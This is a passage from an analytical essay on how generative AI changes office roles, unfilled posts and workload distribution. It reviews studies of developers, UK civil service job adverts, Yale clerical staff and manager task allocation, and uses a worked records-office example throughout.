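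The survey probably overstates how far developers' roles have changed. It asked what AI had made possible, so a developer whose job had become narrower had no reason to mention it. A task somebody had tried once counted as much as one they did every week. Only 8.9% of those invited replied, and 89% of the final sample said AI helped them "a lot" or "quite a bit". Microsoft's developers also have unusually good access to AI tools.

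### Broader roles and new specialists

Unger, Valarini and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Enterprise Software User Roles*, found signs of both broader and narrower jobs. They work for SAP, whose software many large organisations use for accounts, purchasing and personnel. In late 2025 they interviewed 20 people who build applications on SAP's platform or use AI heavily in software development. They also held a 45-minute workshop with 24 developers, software architects, consultants and product owners (the people who decide what a piece of software should do).

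Participants described designers who turn their own designs into working code, and back-end developers who expected to take on whole applications. Participants also saw a need for new specialists to coordinate AI agents, check that AI systems are secure and lawful, and review the agents' output.

Both changes could happen in one office. Suppose an agent in the records office prepares each refund from start to finish. The clerk and the finance specialist might both approve the results, so their roles would overlap and the boundary between handling letters and handling refunds would weaken. But somebody would also have to decide which files the agent may open and how large a refund it may prepare. The office might create a post for this, which would add a boundary between the person who controls the agent and the staff who use it.

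Much of the evidence for shifting job boundaries is a forecast. Unger and colleagues chose people with AI experience, expecting them to have a more realistic view of the future, but acknowledge that this risks confirmation bias. People in the workshop often ticked several roles when asked to describe their own, which could be a sign that roles are blurring. But the researchers had no earlier survey for comparison, and they note that people who use the platform typically fill more than one role anyway.

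### Formal duties

The same study comes closest to providing evidence on formal duties. Unger and colleagues conclude that role definitions "remain fluid", and that it is not yet clear which of the new duties will become separate posts and which will go to people in existing ones. They recommend changing SAP's chart of user types, which sorts people partly by how much code they write, because business staff now write some too. However, teams use the chart to design software, so changing it does not change anyone's job description.

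Colleagues may have to work out who does what long before a personnel department gets involved. For *The Values of Value in AI Adoption*, Cha, Wieczorek and Wong (2026) held workshops in mid-2025 with 15 user experience designers. Within teams, AI raised questions about collaboration, responsibility and rigour. The records office would face similar questions about refunds. If the clerk uses AI to work out a refund and gets it wrong, the finance specialist may reasonably ask who has to correct it.

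Movement between occupations, such as the job changes among Danish chatbot users, is not evidence that job boundaries have shifted, because taking a clerical job does not change the tasks it involves.

### Office logs and European workers' answers

In the randomised trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot, workers with Copilot wrote slightly more documents and spent slightly longer in Word, but both increases were small enough that they could be due to chance. Dillon and colleagues take this as a sign that people did not take on new responsibilities.

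Logs that don't show content are weak evidence about whether job boundaries have shifted. If a clerk writes a decision on a refund instead of a routine letter, she has written one document either way. If she issues the refund in the accounts software, the logs don't record it. The logs can show that people did not produce many more documents, but they reveal much less about whose job it was to write them.

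*From Exposure to Adoption* uses a survey of about 36,600 workers in 35 European countries, conducted face to face and mostly in the first half of 2024. About 12% said they used generative AI at work. When asked about technology's effect on their tasks, 24% said it had removed some and 34% said it had created new ones.

AI users were 13 percentage points more likely than similar non-users to say that technology had removed tasks, and 10 points more likely to say that it had created them. But their jobs may already have been changing. Among people in occupations equally exposed to AI, those who had a say in their organisation's decisions were more likely to use it, and they can probably reshape their own jobs without it.

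To separate the effect of AI from such differences, the study grouped computer users by country and broad occupation. It then predicted each group's AI use from how exposed the occupation was to AI and how common AI was in the country. If AI changes people's tasks, workers in exposed occupations should report more change in countries where AI is widespread than where it is rare, beyond the general differences between countries and between occupations.

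On this test, AI had no detectable effect on either measure. The central estimate is that if AI use in a group rose by 10 percentage points, the share reporting new tasks would rise by 1 point. The published margin of error implies a range from a fall of about 2 points to a rise of about 4.

That range is wide enough to include the Danish results. If 8% to 17% of AI users gain new tasks, as in Denmark, 10 more users in every 100 workers would mean 0.8 to 1.7 more people with new tasks, which is very close to the central European estimate. The match may be a coincidence, since the two studies used different questions. But the European result doesn't contradict the Danish one, and it is better described as "too small to detect" than as "no effect".

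### Developers who became more specialised

*Generative AI and the Nature of Work* (Hoffmann, Boysel and colleagues, 2024) also provides evidence against blurring, because it found a change in the opposite direction. It studied GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a developer types and is a separate product from the Copilot in the office trials. GitHub, a website where developers share and manage code, used a secret formula to rank open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. It gave free Copilot access to the people who maintained the most important projects, those ranked above a cut-off. Developers just above and just below the cut-off should therefore have been much alike, apart from their access to Copilot.

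The data cover two years from July 2022. With free access to the AI, coding rose by 5.4 percentage points as a share of developers' recorded activity. Project management, which includes sorting through bug reports and reviewing other people's changes, fell by 10 points from about 40%. Developers with free access also worked in projects with far fewer collaborators, probably because they asked the AI for help they would once have sought from other people. When AI makes a task quicker to do but handing it over takes as long as before, a specialist has more reason to do it alone.

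The estimated effect on project management looks too large, though. Only about 16% of the developers used Copilot in the first year. If they accounted for the whole average fall of 10 points, each of them would have had to cut project management by about 60 points, but it made up only about 40% of activity to begin with. Developers on the two sides of the cut-off may have differed in some other way. The direction of the effect is easier to believe than its size, since Hoffmann and colleagues also found a shift towards coding using other methods of comparison.

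Developers with free access had also tried about 22% more new programming languages, so they became broader within their own speciality while doing less of the coordination around it. Maintainers of open-source projects, many of them volunteers, are also unusually free to neglect tasks they dislike, whereas a manager in the records office who stopped drawing up the rota would soon get complaints.

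### Assistants, personnel, finance and university offices

None of these studies followed executive assistants, human resources staff, finance departments or university offices before and after they adopted AI. *From Exposure to Adoption* reports that more than 60% of administrative managers said technology had removed some of their tasks or created new ones, which put them among the occupations with the most change. But the question covered all technology, and the study attributes most of the link between AI use and task change to differences between occupations and countries.

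The main evidence on executive assistants is still the Bureau of Labor Statistics' observation about managers doing tasks their assistants used to do. The clearest documented change in who does a clerical task remains the switch from human to AI scribes in Wisconsin.

Developers are probably a poor guide to how fast job boundaries will move in these offices. A back-end developer at Microsoft can usually try to build a screen without asking anyone, and can see within minutes whether it works. A clerk needs authority to issue a refund, and a mistaken refund may go unnoticed until the customer complains or an auditor finds it. Finance departments often deliberately require different people to enter and approve a payment. Personnel files have similar restrictions because they contain confidential information.

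Executive assistants have less protection of this kind. Their employers can let anyone draft a letter, book a train or prepare slides, so if AI makes these tasks easier, managers could take them over without needing new permissions. I therefore expect job boundaries to shift sooner in secretarial work than in finance, though no study has yet compared the two.

Offices could check fairly easily whether job boundaries have shifted. Accounts software usually records who entered and who approved each payment, and calendars record who arranged each meeting. A university could count the share of travel bookings that academics made for themselves before and after it introduced AI, and compare departments that adopted it early with those that adopted it late.

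### Early tools, coarse questions or stable jobs

Coarse measurement explains a good part of the null results. In early 2024, 12% of European workers used AI. If 17% of them had gained a new task, that would be about 2% of the workforce, which is hard to detect when 34% of workers already report new tasks because of technology. The survey question was also poorly suited to detecting role blurring. A clerk who takes over simple refunds from a finance specialist might not say that technology had "created" a task, since the specialist had been doing it for years.

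The age of the tools is only a partial explanation, at least for written work. The Procter & Gamble experiment used GPT-4 in mid-2024, soon after most of the European interviews and while the Copilot trial was still running. AI could already help commercial staff write a reasonably technical proposal. If they did not regularly do so in their ordinary jobs, it was probably because of habit, lack of permission or lack of time to reorganise the work.

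Better tools matter more for tasks that involve other systems or many steps. A chat assistant could explain the refund rules to a clerk, but an agent with access to the accounts can prepare the refund. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* similarly distinguishes between tools that complete small pieces of code and AI that produces the whole piece of work. The first may lead developers to shift time between existing tasks, while the second leaves people mainly to set goals and judge the result. The studies of 2022 to 2024 could hardly have detected that change in people's role, but some of the Microsoft developers described it in 2026.

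Some of the stability was probably real. Having more licensed colleagues made little difference in the Copilot trial, from which Dillon and colleagues conclude that larger shifts in responsibility take time and an effort by the whole organisation. In a survey that asked about AI directly, most Danish chatbot users also reported no new tasks. Chat assistants therefore probably did not change the boundaries of most jobs up to the end of 2024, although a minority of people took on tasks that were new to them. The evidence on agents comes mostly from software developers and is too limited for even a rough estimate for office staff.

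## What hiring cuts and merged roles do to the remaining jobs

Job boundaries can also shift without anybody deciding to redraw them. A clerk retires, her manager thinks AI can do much of her work, and the office doesn't advertise the post. Her colleagues then take on whatever AI can't do.

Suppose the clerk in the records office worked a 40-hour week.

| Task | Hours a week | Share AI could do | Hours left for a person |
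|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | 20 | 80% | 4 |
| Filing | 8 | 50% | 4 |
| Counter and telephone | 12 | None | 12 |
| Total | 40 | 50% | 20 |

AI frees 20 of the clerk's hours for other work if she stays. If she leaves and the office doesn't replace her, it saves her whole salary, but AI covers only half of her hours. The finance specialist and the manager have to cover the other 20, ten hours each. Most of that time is at the counter, so they can't put it off. Their workload rises and their roles become less distinct, since the finance specialist now also answers the telephone.

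The remaining colleagues are better off if AI also saves time on their own tasks. In a team of *n* people with equal hours, the others can absorb a lost post without extra work if AI saves at least 1/*n* of the whole team's time. Four clerks working 40 hours a week would need a saving of 25%. If AI saved only 15%, the three who remained would each have about 45 hours of work a week (4 × 40 × 0.85 ÷ 3). Danish office clerks estimated that they saved 2.2%, which would cover one lost post in a team of about 45. AI agents may save much more, but a small office would still need a far larger percentage saving than a big one to cut a post without adding work for the others. This calculation also assumes that the remaining staff do their former colleague's tasks as quickly as she did.

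### Exposure varies most within a role

When a post is lost, the work left for the remaining staff depends on how much of the job AI can do. In *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams*, Ledingham, Hollins and colleagues (2026) estimated how much AI could do in the UK Civil Service, which employs more than half a million people. They used a language model to extract 2.7 million tasks from 283,484 job adverts from 2018 to 2026. Eight models from different developers then scored each task from 0 to 1 for the share of its content that current AI could perform, and the researchers averaged the scores. They weighted the adverts to match the actual workforce and assumed that the tasks listed first in an advert take up most of the week.

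By this measure, AI could do 36.3% of the average role. Differences among tasks within the same role account for 65.3% of the variation in scores, and differences between roles account for the other 34.7%. Profession and grade together explain only 4.0%, so a job title is a poor guide to how much of a particular post AI could take over.

Exposure to AI varies mainly within roles rather than between them, so a department that removes a post also loses the person who did the tasks AI can't do. At the average exposure, an unfilled post with a 37-hour week would leave nearly 24 hours of work. Ledingham and colleagues put about 6% of staff in "displacement" roles, where exposure is high for nearly every task. Even in these roles, average exposure is 48%, which would leave 19 hours of work.

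The same gap appears in the study's money figures, where salaries multiplied by exposure come to £7.5 billion a year, out of a salary bill of £21.1 billion. But a department that doesn't refill a post saves the whole salary. The difference between that and the exposed part is roughly the value of the work that colleagues must take on or the department must drop.

Scores vary within roles, but not extremely. The published variances imply that a typical task scores about 12 percentage points above or below its role's average, a much narrower spread than in the records office example. Averaging the models' scores may have hidden some of the variation. The tasks whose scores differed most between models were largely clerical. About half the models scored these tasks near zero and half scored them high, typically because they differed over whether a person had to be involved. The average for such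 a task is a middling score that no model gave.

Fifteen specialists in AI tools for the Civil Service scored 71 of the tasks. Their average scores closely matched the models' (correlation 0.89), although the specialists often disagreed with one another. Job adverts tend to leave out routine administration, so some roles are probably more exposed than they look. The scores apply to the AI of late 2025 and early 2026. Earlier versions of two of the models gave scores about 0.1 lower, which suggests that the estimates will keep rising as AI improves.

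### Fewer adverts for exposed jobs

Ledingham and colleagues also tested whether departments now advertise fewer of the exposed jobs. They sorted adverts into 949 groups by department, profession and grade, and calculated each group's exposure from adverts published before ChatGPT's release. They then compared the number of posts advertised in each group with its earlier level.

In the second year after ChatGPT's release, groups whose exposure was one standard deviation (about 5 percentage points) higher advertised 10.4% fewer posts. That figure is for a group that advertised three posts a month, so it means about four fewer a year. The link was weaker in the first year, when it could have been due to chance, but it lasted until the data ended in March 2026.

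This is an association, and the researchers had no data on which departments used AI. Ordinary budget cuts may have affected exposed jobs more, for instance if departments protected front-line posts. The decline was gradual, with no sharp break around the 2023 and 2024 spring budgets, and it remained after a separate adjustment for administrative grades. A single budget decision is therefore an unlikely cause, but gradual cuts to office jobs could produce much the same pattern. Departments also advertise less when fewer people leave, in which case the remaining staff have no extra work to take on.

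If departments are cutting posts, they are probably doing so mostly by not replacing people who leave. Civil Service rules commit employers to trying to avoid compulsory redundancies, and 74% of those who left in 2026 resigned or retired. The posts that disappear would then depend partly on who leaves. For example, a team could lose the person who staffs its counter and keep three who write letters.

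The UK decline became clear only from November 2023, and the American time diaries end that year. This timing fits Jiang and colleagues' view that lost jobs don't explain the longer hours in the diaries.

### Hiring shifts and rewritten adverts

Employers can also keep hiring for a job but ask for different tasks. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (Wang, Wei and Wang, 2026) separated this change from shifts in hiring, using a sample of 9.4 million US job adverts from January 2021 to June 2025. A language model extracted the tasks from each advert and classified them by whether generative AI could greatly reduce the time they took.

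For example, suppose half of an employer's adverts are for clerks who write letters, with an exposure of 0.6, and half are for clerks at the counter, with an exposure of 0.2. The average exposure is 0.4. Later, only 40% of the adverts are for letter writers, and the counter adverts no longer mention writing up notes, which lowers their exposure to 0.1. The average falls to 0.3.

| Source of the change | Calculation | Effect on average exposure |
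|---|---|---|
| Different mix of jobs | −0.1 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 | −0.04 |
| Different tasks in the same jobs | 0.5 × −0.1 | −0.05 |
| Both at once | 0.1 × −0.1 | −0.01 |

In the real data, from the third quarter of 2023 onwards, changes in the mix of jobs accounted for 52% of the fall in exposure to AI, and changes in the tasks within those jobs accounted for 39.5%. The rest came from the interaction between the two. Among senior jobs, 71% of the change came from the mix, while among junior jobs both the mix and the tasks contributed.

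The UK study held each job's exposure fixed and mainly compared the number of adverts, so it would miss most of the rewriting that Wang and colleagues found. Both studies suggest that hiring has moved away from exposed jobs, but the American evidence that AI is the cause is no stronger than the UK evidence. Average exposure in US adverts stopped rising in early 2022, months before ChatGPT was released, and partly recovered after 2023.

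Neither study measures workload. If a task disappears from an advert, AI may now do it, a colleague may have inherited it, or the employer may have stopped mentioning it. *Generative-AI and the transformation of workforce* (Popa, Oprea and Bâra, 2026) reports that mentions of data entry fell and mentions of AI skills rose in about 157,000 adverts from 2018 to 2025. But the paper combines 13 public sources, some of which collect only AI or data jobs, so part of the trend may be due to differences in which sources cover each year.

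### Jobs redesigned by a language model

Ledingham and colleagues also used language models to redesign Civil Service jobs based on job adverts. No department carried out any of these changes, and no manager or postholder checked them, so they may be quite different from what an office would do.

In one exercise, a model revised 10,000 roles with high but uneven exposure to AI. It removed the tasks it classified as doable by AI, wrote a replacement for each, and proposed extra work if this freed any time. Administration fell from 30.0% to 24.6% of working time, while assurance (reviewing and checking) rose from 8.7% to 14.5%. In a 37-hour week, that is about two hours less administration and two hours more checking. Two-thirds of the replacement tasks explicitly involved checking AI output, so a clerk who used to draft replies would instead check the AI's drafts.

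About half of the roles with a replaced task had time left over, an average of 2.7 hours a week. The model filled it mostly with trackers, regular summaries and sample checks, much of which AI could also do. When the researchers instructed it to add only work that AI couldn't already do well, the share of added tasks involving direct contact with people rose from 23% to 44%. An employer who wants the saved time to be used to serve the public would probably have to say so.

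These results depend on which model is used. In a pilot with 100 roles, a weaker model wrote replacement tasks that were hardly less exposed than the ones it removed. Some of the improvement may also come from wording, because "review the AI-drafted report" gets a lower exposure score than "write the report" even if the person's day barely changes.

### Teams that lose one post

The other exercise allowed tasks to move between people in 80 fairly exposed teams, which had 1,256 posts in total. The researchers assumed that each team lost exactly one post, so the 6.4% fall in headcount follows from that assumption. They used a model to choose which post to cut, mark other tasks that AI could do, and regroup the remaining work into new roles.

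The number of distinct roles fell 17.7%, from 603 to 496. It fell faster than the number of posts because the model merged at least two roles in 66 of the 80 teams. Most of this role blurring was between roles of similar seniority, which accounted for 100 of the 120 merged roles. Departments may also use nearly identical adverts for different jobs, so some of the overlap may exist only in the adverts.

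Junior posts fell by 13.6% and middle-grade posts by 6.7%, while senior posts rose by 1.5%. The model never selected a senior role for a cut. Ledingham and colleagues warn that cutting junior posts may erode the experience people need to oversee AI.

The published hours show where the work went.

| | Hours a week |
|---|---|
| Original work | 46,472 |
| Work removed with the 80 posts | −2,347 |
| Work AI takes over from the remaining staff | −4,278 |
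| New work the model added | +3,369 |
| Work after the redesign | 43,216 |
| Hours the remaining staff have | 43,512 |

Everyone's work fits into their week because the researchers capped each role's work at its holders' hours. Their main results also leave out 26 of the 106 teams they started with, because the work in those teams either left almost no slack or didn't fit cleanly. The exercise therefore can't show how often a lost post would overload colleagues.

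The 80 posts supplied 2,960 hours of work a week, and by the model's estimate, 79% of that work could be cut along with them. The other 613 hours would pass to the 1,176 remaining posts, adding about half an hour a week to each. This result depends on the 79% figure, which I think is too high. In the three teams that the study describes in detail, average exposure was between 43% and 48%. The model tended to pick more exposed roles, but few of them are likely to be nearly twice as exposed as their team. However, some of the removed work duplicated what colleagues already did, which would justify a higher figure in those teams.

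If only half of the cut post's work could be eliminated, each remaining person would have an extra hour and a quarter of work a week on average. In a team of five, each of the four who stay would have more than four and a half extra hours. They avoid this in the exercise because the model projects that AI will save a further 4,278 hours in their own jobs. If an office cuts the post before AI has saved those hours, the colleagues have to do the extra work until it does.

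The remaining staff don't get a lighter week, because the researchers asked the model to fill their spare time with work that needs a person, and it filled 92% of that time. Nearly four in ten of the added tasks were checks on AI output or cases that AI couldn't handle.

The exercise also assumes that people do inherited tasks as fast as the colleague who left, and that merged roles need no extra coordination.

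### Clerical staff at Yale

Real cuts are harder to study because employers seldom record who takes over the tasks. Local 34-UNITE HERE, the union for clerical and technical workers at Yale University, blames AI for a gradual loss of posts. Its paper *Artificial University* uses the term "passive automation" for employers giving AI more administrative work so that they don't have to replace people who quit or retire.

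Yale introduced Clarity, a platform that gives staff access to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, in late 2024. The union's membership peaked at 4,112 in April 2025, according to Deminne (2026), in *Yale clerical workers say automation is eroding their jobs*. It now has 3,933 members, about 4% fewer. But Yale also imposed a hiring freeze in June 2025 and offered a retirement incentive in April 2026, and either could explain the decline even if AI had no effect.

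One member told a rally in October 2026 that she does the work of three people because Yale doesn't replace people who leave. She also said she was under constant pressure to use Clarity to cope with the understaffing. Her account, in which understaffing leads to the use of AI, is plausible where money is tight. In Times Higher Education's report on university administration, Ant Bagshaw argues that staff cuts are the "only place that real and sustained savings can be made". A university that has to make cuts anyway may remove posts first and hope that AI fills the gap.

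The union did not measure workload before and after posts disappeared. It surveyed members in March 2025 and received 2,455 responses. The published result on AI is that 29% said AI or automation was in use in their departments. The union also published the report during contract negotiations, which gave it a reason to stress the harm. A better study would list the tasks of each empty post, record who does them six months later and how long they take, and compare the results with posts that Yale refilled.

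The union's accounts are more useful on how individual jobs changed. Tamera Sternberger, who works in fundraising, used to spend weeks drafting and revising emails to donors. Writing and editing made up at least half of her job. Her managers now produce the emails almost entirely with AI, while she organises events, moves equipment and sets up rooms. She kept her post but lost much of its skilled work, which moved up to her managers, as the handover model predicts for tasks that AI makes quick.

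### What unions have agreed with employers

Under a 2022 memorandum agreed with its clerical staff, Yale must give 90 days' notice before it introduces technology that could substantially alter their work. The union says Yale gave no such notice for Clarity, and it has filed a grievance that may go to arbitration. Yale maintains that staff use AI voluntarily. Its unions were still pressing for protections in late October, according to Glesby (2026) in *Yale labor unions push for AI protections*.

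Notice gives staff time to object but doesn't keep a post filled. The contract that Locals 34 and 35 (2022) signed with Yale also contains a memorandum on one-for-one replacement, but it applies to Local 35, which represents service and maintenance workers. Requiring the employer to replace everyone who leaves would be the most direct protection against passive automation. It would also preserve posts whose work AI really had taken over, so employers have good reason to resist it.

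The largest recent agreement for clerical staff is a five-year contract at the University of California. Members approved it in July 2026 with 99% of votes in favour, according to Daily Bruin's *Teamsters Local 2010 strikes five-year agreement with UC, increasing minimum wage* (2026). It covers 22,000 workers by the union's count, or about 18,820 according to the University of California's *UC and Teamsters Build on Bargaining Progress, Reach Additional Agreements*. Teamsters Local 2010 announced in *VICTORY* that the contract has a new article on workforce technology, which protects "our jobs and professional judgment" from AI and other new tools. When the union proposed the article in May, it described the aim in *CX Teamsters Close to a Deal with UC* as protection from surveillance and job loss. Neither description mentions the workload of people whose colleagues leave.

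Protection against layoffs may not protect the remaining staff from extra work when vacancies go unfilled. The AFT, a US union for teachers and other professionals, reproduces an agreement that bars Eastern Illinois University from laying off covered staff "as a direct result" of using generative AI (AFT, 2026). An unfilled vacancy isn't a layoff, and an employer can often cite its budget as the direct cause of job cuts. The AFT also offers its local unions model contract language that covers workload as well as job security.

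Unions have sought a say in how employers use AI. MIT Sloan's *What employers can learn from Kaiser Permanente’s AI labor deal* describes an agreement to involve the US health care provider's workers in decisions about AI. Public-sector unions in Ontario have also proposed AI clauses, but an arbitration ruling there shows that employers are resisting these clauses, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *Ontario public sector unions push for AI protections at bargaining table* (2026).

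A narrower clause might be easier to agree on. It would require the manager to list a post's tasks before leaving it empty, and to state which tasks AI will do, which a named colleague will do and which will stop. In the records office, the list would show that somebody still has to spend 12 hours a week at the counter.

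## Whether proficient AI users absorb more work

When an office leaves a post empty, somebody has to take on the work that AI can't do. One prediction is that it goes to whoever uses AI best. People with the same tools save different amounts of time, so one clerk finishes before the others. Her manager or a colleague notices and gives her more work, but her salary stays the same.

Schawbel (2026) argues more broadly, in *How AI turned your best work into the bare minimum*, that when AI frees somebody's afternoon, employers assume they can fill it with the next assignment. That would add work for everybody who uses AI. The narrower claim about proficient users predicts that they end up with more work than colleagues who use AI less well.

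### Two clerks and 90 cases

Suppose two clerks in a records office share 90 cases a week. With the same AI tool, one needs 6 minutes per case and the other needs 12.

| How the manager divides the cases | Faster clerk | Slower clerk | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal hours | 60 cases, 6 hours | 30 cases, 6 hours | 12 hours |
| Equal cases | 45 cases, 4.5 hours | 45 cases, 9 hours | 13.5 hours |
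| Every case to the faster clerk | 90 cases, 9 hours | None | 9 hours |

When clerks take the next case from a shared queue as soon as they are free, faster clerks handle more cases but work the same hours as their colleagues. A clerk who is twice as fast would handle 60 cases in the time her colleague handles 30, though she may find the 60 more tiring.

A manager who wants to use as little staff time as possible would give her every case. She would then spend 9 hours a week on cases and her colleague none, but she might not work longer than before. If both clerks took 12 minutes per case before they had AI and split the cases equally, each spent 9 hours a week on them then too. Since AI has halved her time per case, she works longer than before only if she gets more than 90 cases a week, or other tasks that take more time than she saves.

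The slower clerk may be the one who ends up overworked. Suppose the manager sees the faster clerk finish 60 cases in 6 hours and asks both of them for 60. The slower clerk would then need 12 hours. A general rise in expectations, like the one Schawbel describes, would hurt her more than it would hurt her skilled colleague.

### How much colleagues differ

People seem to get better at using AI with practice. In a March report on the use of its chatbot Claude, Anthropic (2026) compared people who had signed up at least six months earlier with newer users. The longer-standing users were about 5 percentage points more likely to have a conversation that Claude itself judged successful. The gap was 3 points for the same kinds of task, and 4 after also adjusting for the model, the purpose and the country. But people who got poor results may have given up on Claude within six months, which would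 make the remaining users look more skilled than they are.

This gap is much smaller than the one between the two clerks. If a clerk spends 10 minutes repairing each faulty draft, four fewer faulty drafts in every hundred would save her 24 seconds a letter on average. Larger differences may come from how much of a task people hand over to AI. In Epoch AI's July 2026 survey, workers saved time on 37% of the tasks where AI did part of the work, and on 53% of those where it did most or all of it. But people probably hand over whole tasks when the tasks are easy for AI, so skill can't explain all of that difference.

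In some jobs, AI helps the least experienced staff most. AI Native Landscape summarises a study by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond of 5,172 customer support agents who used an early AI assistant. Agents with less than two months in the job became 34% more productive, while the most experienced gained almost nothing, because the AI gave novices advice that experts already knew.

AI can reduce a skilled worker's share of the work if it speeds up less skilled colleagues more. Suppose an experienced clerk handles five cases an hour and a new one handles three. If they share a queue of 90 cases, the experienced clerk does about 56 of them. If AI makes the new clerk 34% faster and doesn't help the experienced one, the experienced clerk does about 50.

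AI can also widen the gap between more and less skilled colleagues. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a field experiment that randomly assigned 3,144 customers to 40 sales agents, who worked with or without an AI chatbot. The chatbot did the early, simpler work and left the harder part to people. The more skilled agents benefited most and reported more freedom and motivation, while the less skilled reported stress and lower morale. Something similar could happen in the records office if an AI agent processes routine requests and leaves only disputes, which the most capable clerk handles best. The sales chatbot is closer to current AI agents, while the support agents' assistant is closer to the chat assistants of 2023 to 2025, so the gap may be more likely to grow now than it was then.

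People who are good at their jobs aren't always good with AI. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in customer service at Alibaba, found that top performers who used AI took longer to respond and more of their customers tried again immediately. A manager who assumes the best clerk is also the best AI user could give extra work to someone AI has slowed down.

A proficient user may also be fast at only one task. Suh and Oh found that about 70% of the time a Korean worker saved came from a single task. A clerk who writes letters in half the usual time may take as long as anyone else to write meeting minutes. If her manager uses the time she saves to give her more minutes to write, she will do that extra work no faster than her colleagues.

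### Who notices the spare time

Administrative workers can keep the time AI saves them if nobody knows about it, and Korean workers seem to have taken part of that time as rest. Emergency doctors hid spare capacity long before generative AI. *Teamwork and Moral Hazard* (Chan, 2016) found that they kept patients longer when they expected more work to arrive. They did this more when a nurse assigned the patients than when the doctors divided them among themselves. Patients' stays were 11–15% shorter under the doctors' own system, according to Stanford FSI's *Increasing efficiency in the ER though teamwork among physicians*. The nurse was often in another room, while the doctors could see how busy their colleagues were.

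A clerk may likewise find it easier to hide spare time from a manager down the corridor than from a colleague at the next desk. Working from home would hide it from both, unless the office's software counts finished cases.

Most people don't seem to hide that they use AI. Atlassian, which sells software for teamwork, surveyed 1,006 US knowledge workers in spring 2026, and nearly 80% said they were entirely open about their use with managers and colleagues. But workers can be open about using AI without disclosing how much time it saves them.

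Managers who know that AI saves their staff time may still not direct how that time is used. HR Dive reports that in BCG's 2026 survey, 66% of white-collar staff without managerial duties said they had received no meaningful guidance on what to do with the time saved. This suggests that many employers have no deliberate policy of giving more work to the fastest users.

Expectations can rise even without a policy. *Computer-Based U.S. Workers Report Higher Work Demands After AI Use* (Mercer, 2026) describes an October 2026 poll of 1,068 full-time US workers for Hubstaff, a company that sells time-tracking software. Among AI users, 46% said their employer expected them to handle more after they started to use AI, and 5% said it expected less. When people were asked what they did with the time they saved, 39% said they finished earlier and 26% said they took on additional tasks. The two results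 are compatible, since a clerk who has to finish more cases may still go home sooner. Hubstaff did not weight its results to match the workforce, and the published figures don't compare good AI users with poor ones.

Managers can also raise expectations without knowing how fast anyone works. A participant in *Technostress in the Age of AI* (2026), a preliminary study of software professionals, complained that "my bosses think I can finish everything much faster" and that they were assigning more work with less time to do it. Managers could form that belief from AI advertising as easily as from watching a proficient user.

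### Who gets the extra task

Searches found no study of whether managers give employees more work because those employees use AI well. The closest evidence comes from Bae and Woolley's *Managers Allocate Additional Tasks to Intrinsically Motivated Employees* (2026), which examines how managers choose someone for a task outside the normal job, using experiments with more than 4,300 people.

In one study, managers with two direct reports rated how much each employee enjoyed the work, then assigned tasks such as filing paperwork or planning an office party. According to Northeastern Global News' *The downside of managers relying too heavily on ‘intrinsically motivated’ workers* (2026), 55% chose the employee who seemed more motivated, even after the researchers allowed for job performance. This is slightly above the 50% expected by chance.

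The preference was stronger in a laboratory experiment with 100 people in groups of three. Two members of each group did data entry for eight minutes, and the one who completed more won a $5 bonus. The third acted as manager and had to take one of them off data entry to do another task. Managers picked the more motivated worker 74% of the time, knowing that the worker could lose the bonus as a result. Only about 30% of the more motivated workers won the bonus, compared with the roughly 50% expected if neither motivation nor the extra task had made a difference.

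Bae and Woolley attribute the choice to managers' mistaken belief that people who enjoy their main work will also enjoy the extra task, and so be less likely to burn out. Managers expected the extra work to reduce job satisfaction by 0.2 points, but motivated employees reported a drop of one point. In an administrative example from the research, reported by Quartz, a manager needed one of her finance staff to take notes at an important weekly meeting. She knew two who could do it well and usually picked the one with a reputation for helping.

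*The burden of responsibility* (Koval et al., 2015) found that people also assign more work to those with high self-control. In one experiment, students delegating essays for proofreading gave more of them to students with more self-control, according to Government Executive's *Being a Go-Getter Is No Fun* (2015). Managers also tend to give unpaid extra work to loyal employees, according to the World Economic Forum's *Here's how managers choose workers for unpaid work, according to research* (2023). The lead researcher attributed this partly to managers' belief that loyalty includes a duty to make sacrifices for the company.

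Koval also found that observers thought people with high self-control put in less effort than others, but those people did not think so themselves. This result may apply especially well to AI users. A manager who sees a finished letter after six minutes could easily underestimate a proficient user's effort, because the manager doesn't see her read the file and correct the draft.

These findings make it plausible that people skilled with AI are given more work, particularly if they are also keen and reliable. But none of the experiments tested AI skill, and they mostly measured who was given one more task, which is weak evidence about hours worked over a year. Bae and Woolley's study of managers and their own staff also controlled for performance, so the effect it found came from apparent enjoyment rather than speed. A clerk who is quick with AI but visibly bored might therefore not be asked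 to take the meeting notes.

Work that would have gone to a proficient AI user may instead go directly to AI. Epoch AI found that US workers now give AI some of the work they used to give to other people. A manager with a capable AI agent might ask it to write up a meeting instead of asking the fastest clerk.

### Whether pay follows

If both clerks earn £25 an hour and work 6 hours on the shared queue, the office pays £2.50 for each case the faster clerk completes and £5 for each of her colleague's. Whether the faster clerk receives any of that difference depends on her employer's pay system and her other options. Koval summarised the complaint of reliable staff as "Why should you do more work for the same reward".

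By the end of 2024, Danish chatbot users had seen no detectable gain in average pay over non-users, which supports the pessimistic view. But that average includes both skilled and unskilled users, so the most proficient could have received raises that it doesn't show.

Some employers may pay AI users less. *The AI Penalty* (Kim, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2026) reports 13 studies with 4,956 participants, who consistently set lower pay for workers who used AI than for those who did not. They did this with real payments to gig workers as well as in imagined cases, and they thought AI users deserved less credit for the result. They reduced pay by less where an employment contract made cuts harder, so a salaried clerk is more likely to miss a bonus than to have her wages reduced.

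A proficient user who is given more work can leave. If the faster clerk resigns and her colleague takes over all 90 cases, the colleague will spend 18 hours a week on cases instead of 6. The threat of leaving should give the faster clerk some bargaining power if her manager knows how much she does. Pay grew faster for Danish chatbot users who changed occupation, though not necessarily because of AI.

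AI users are fairly optimistic about their prospects. For a June report, Anthropic (2026) linked survey answers from about 9,700 Claude users to records of how they used it. Among the respondents, 57% said that AI had made their skills more valuable. Those who most often handed Claude a whole task expected the largest benefits for their pay and their chances of finding a job. These benefits were only expected, and people who regularly use Claude probably think better of AI than most clerks do. About 30% of respondents worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of US workers.

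### What colleagues think of open AI users

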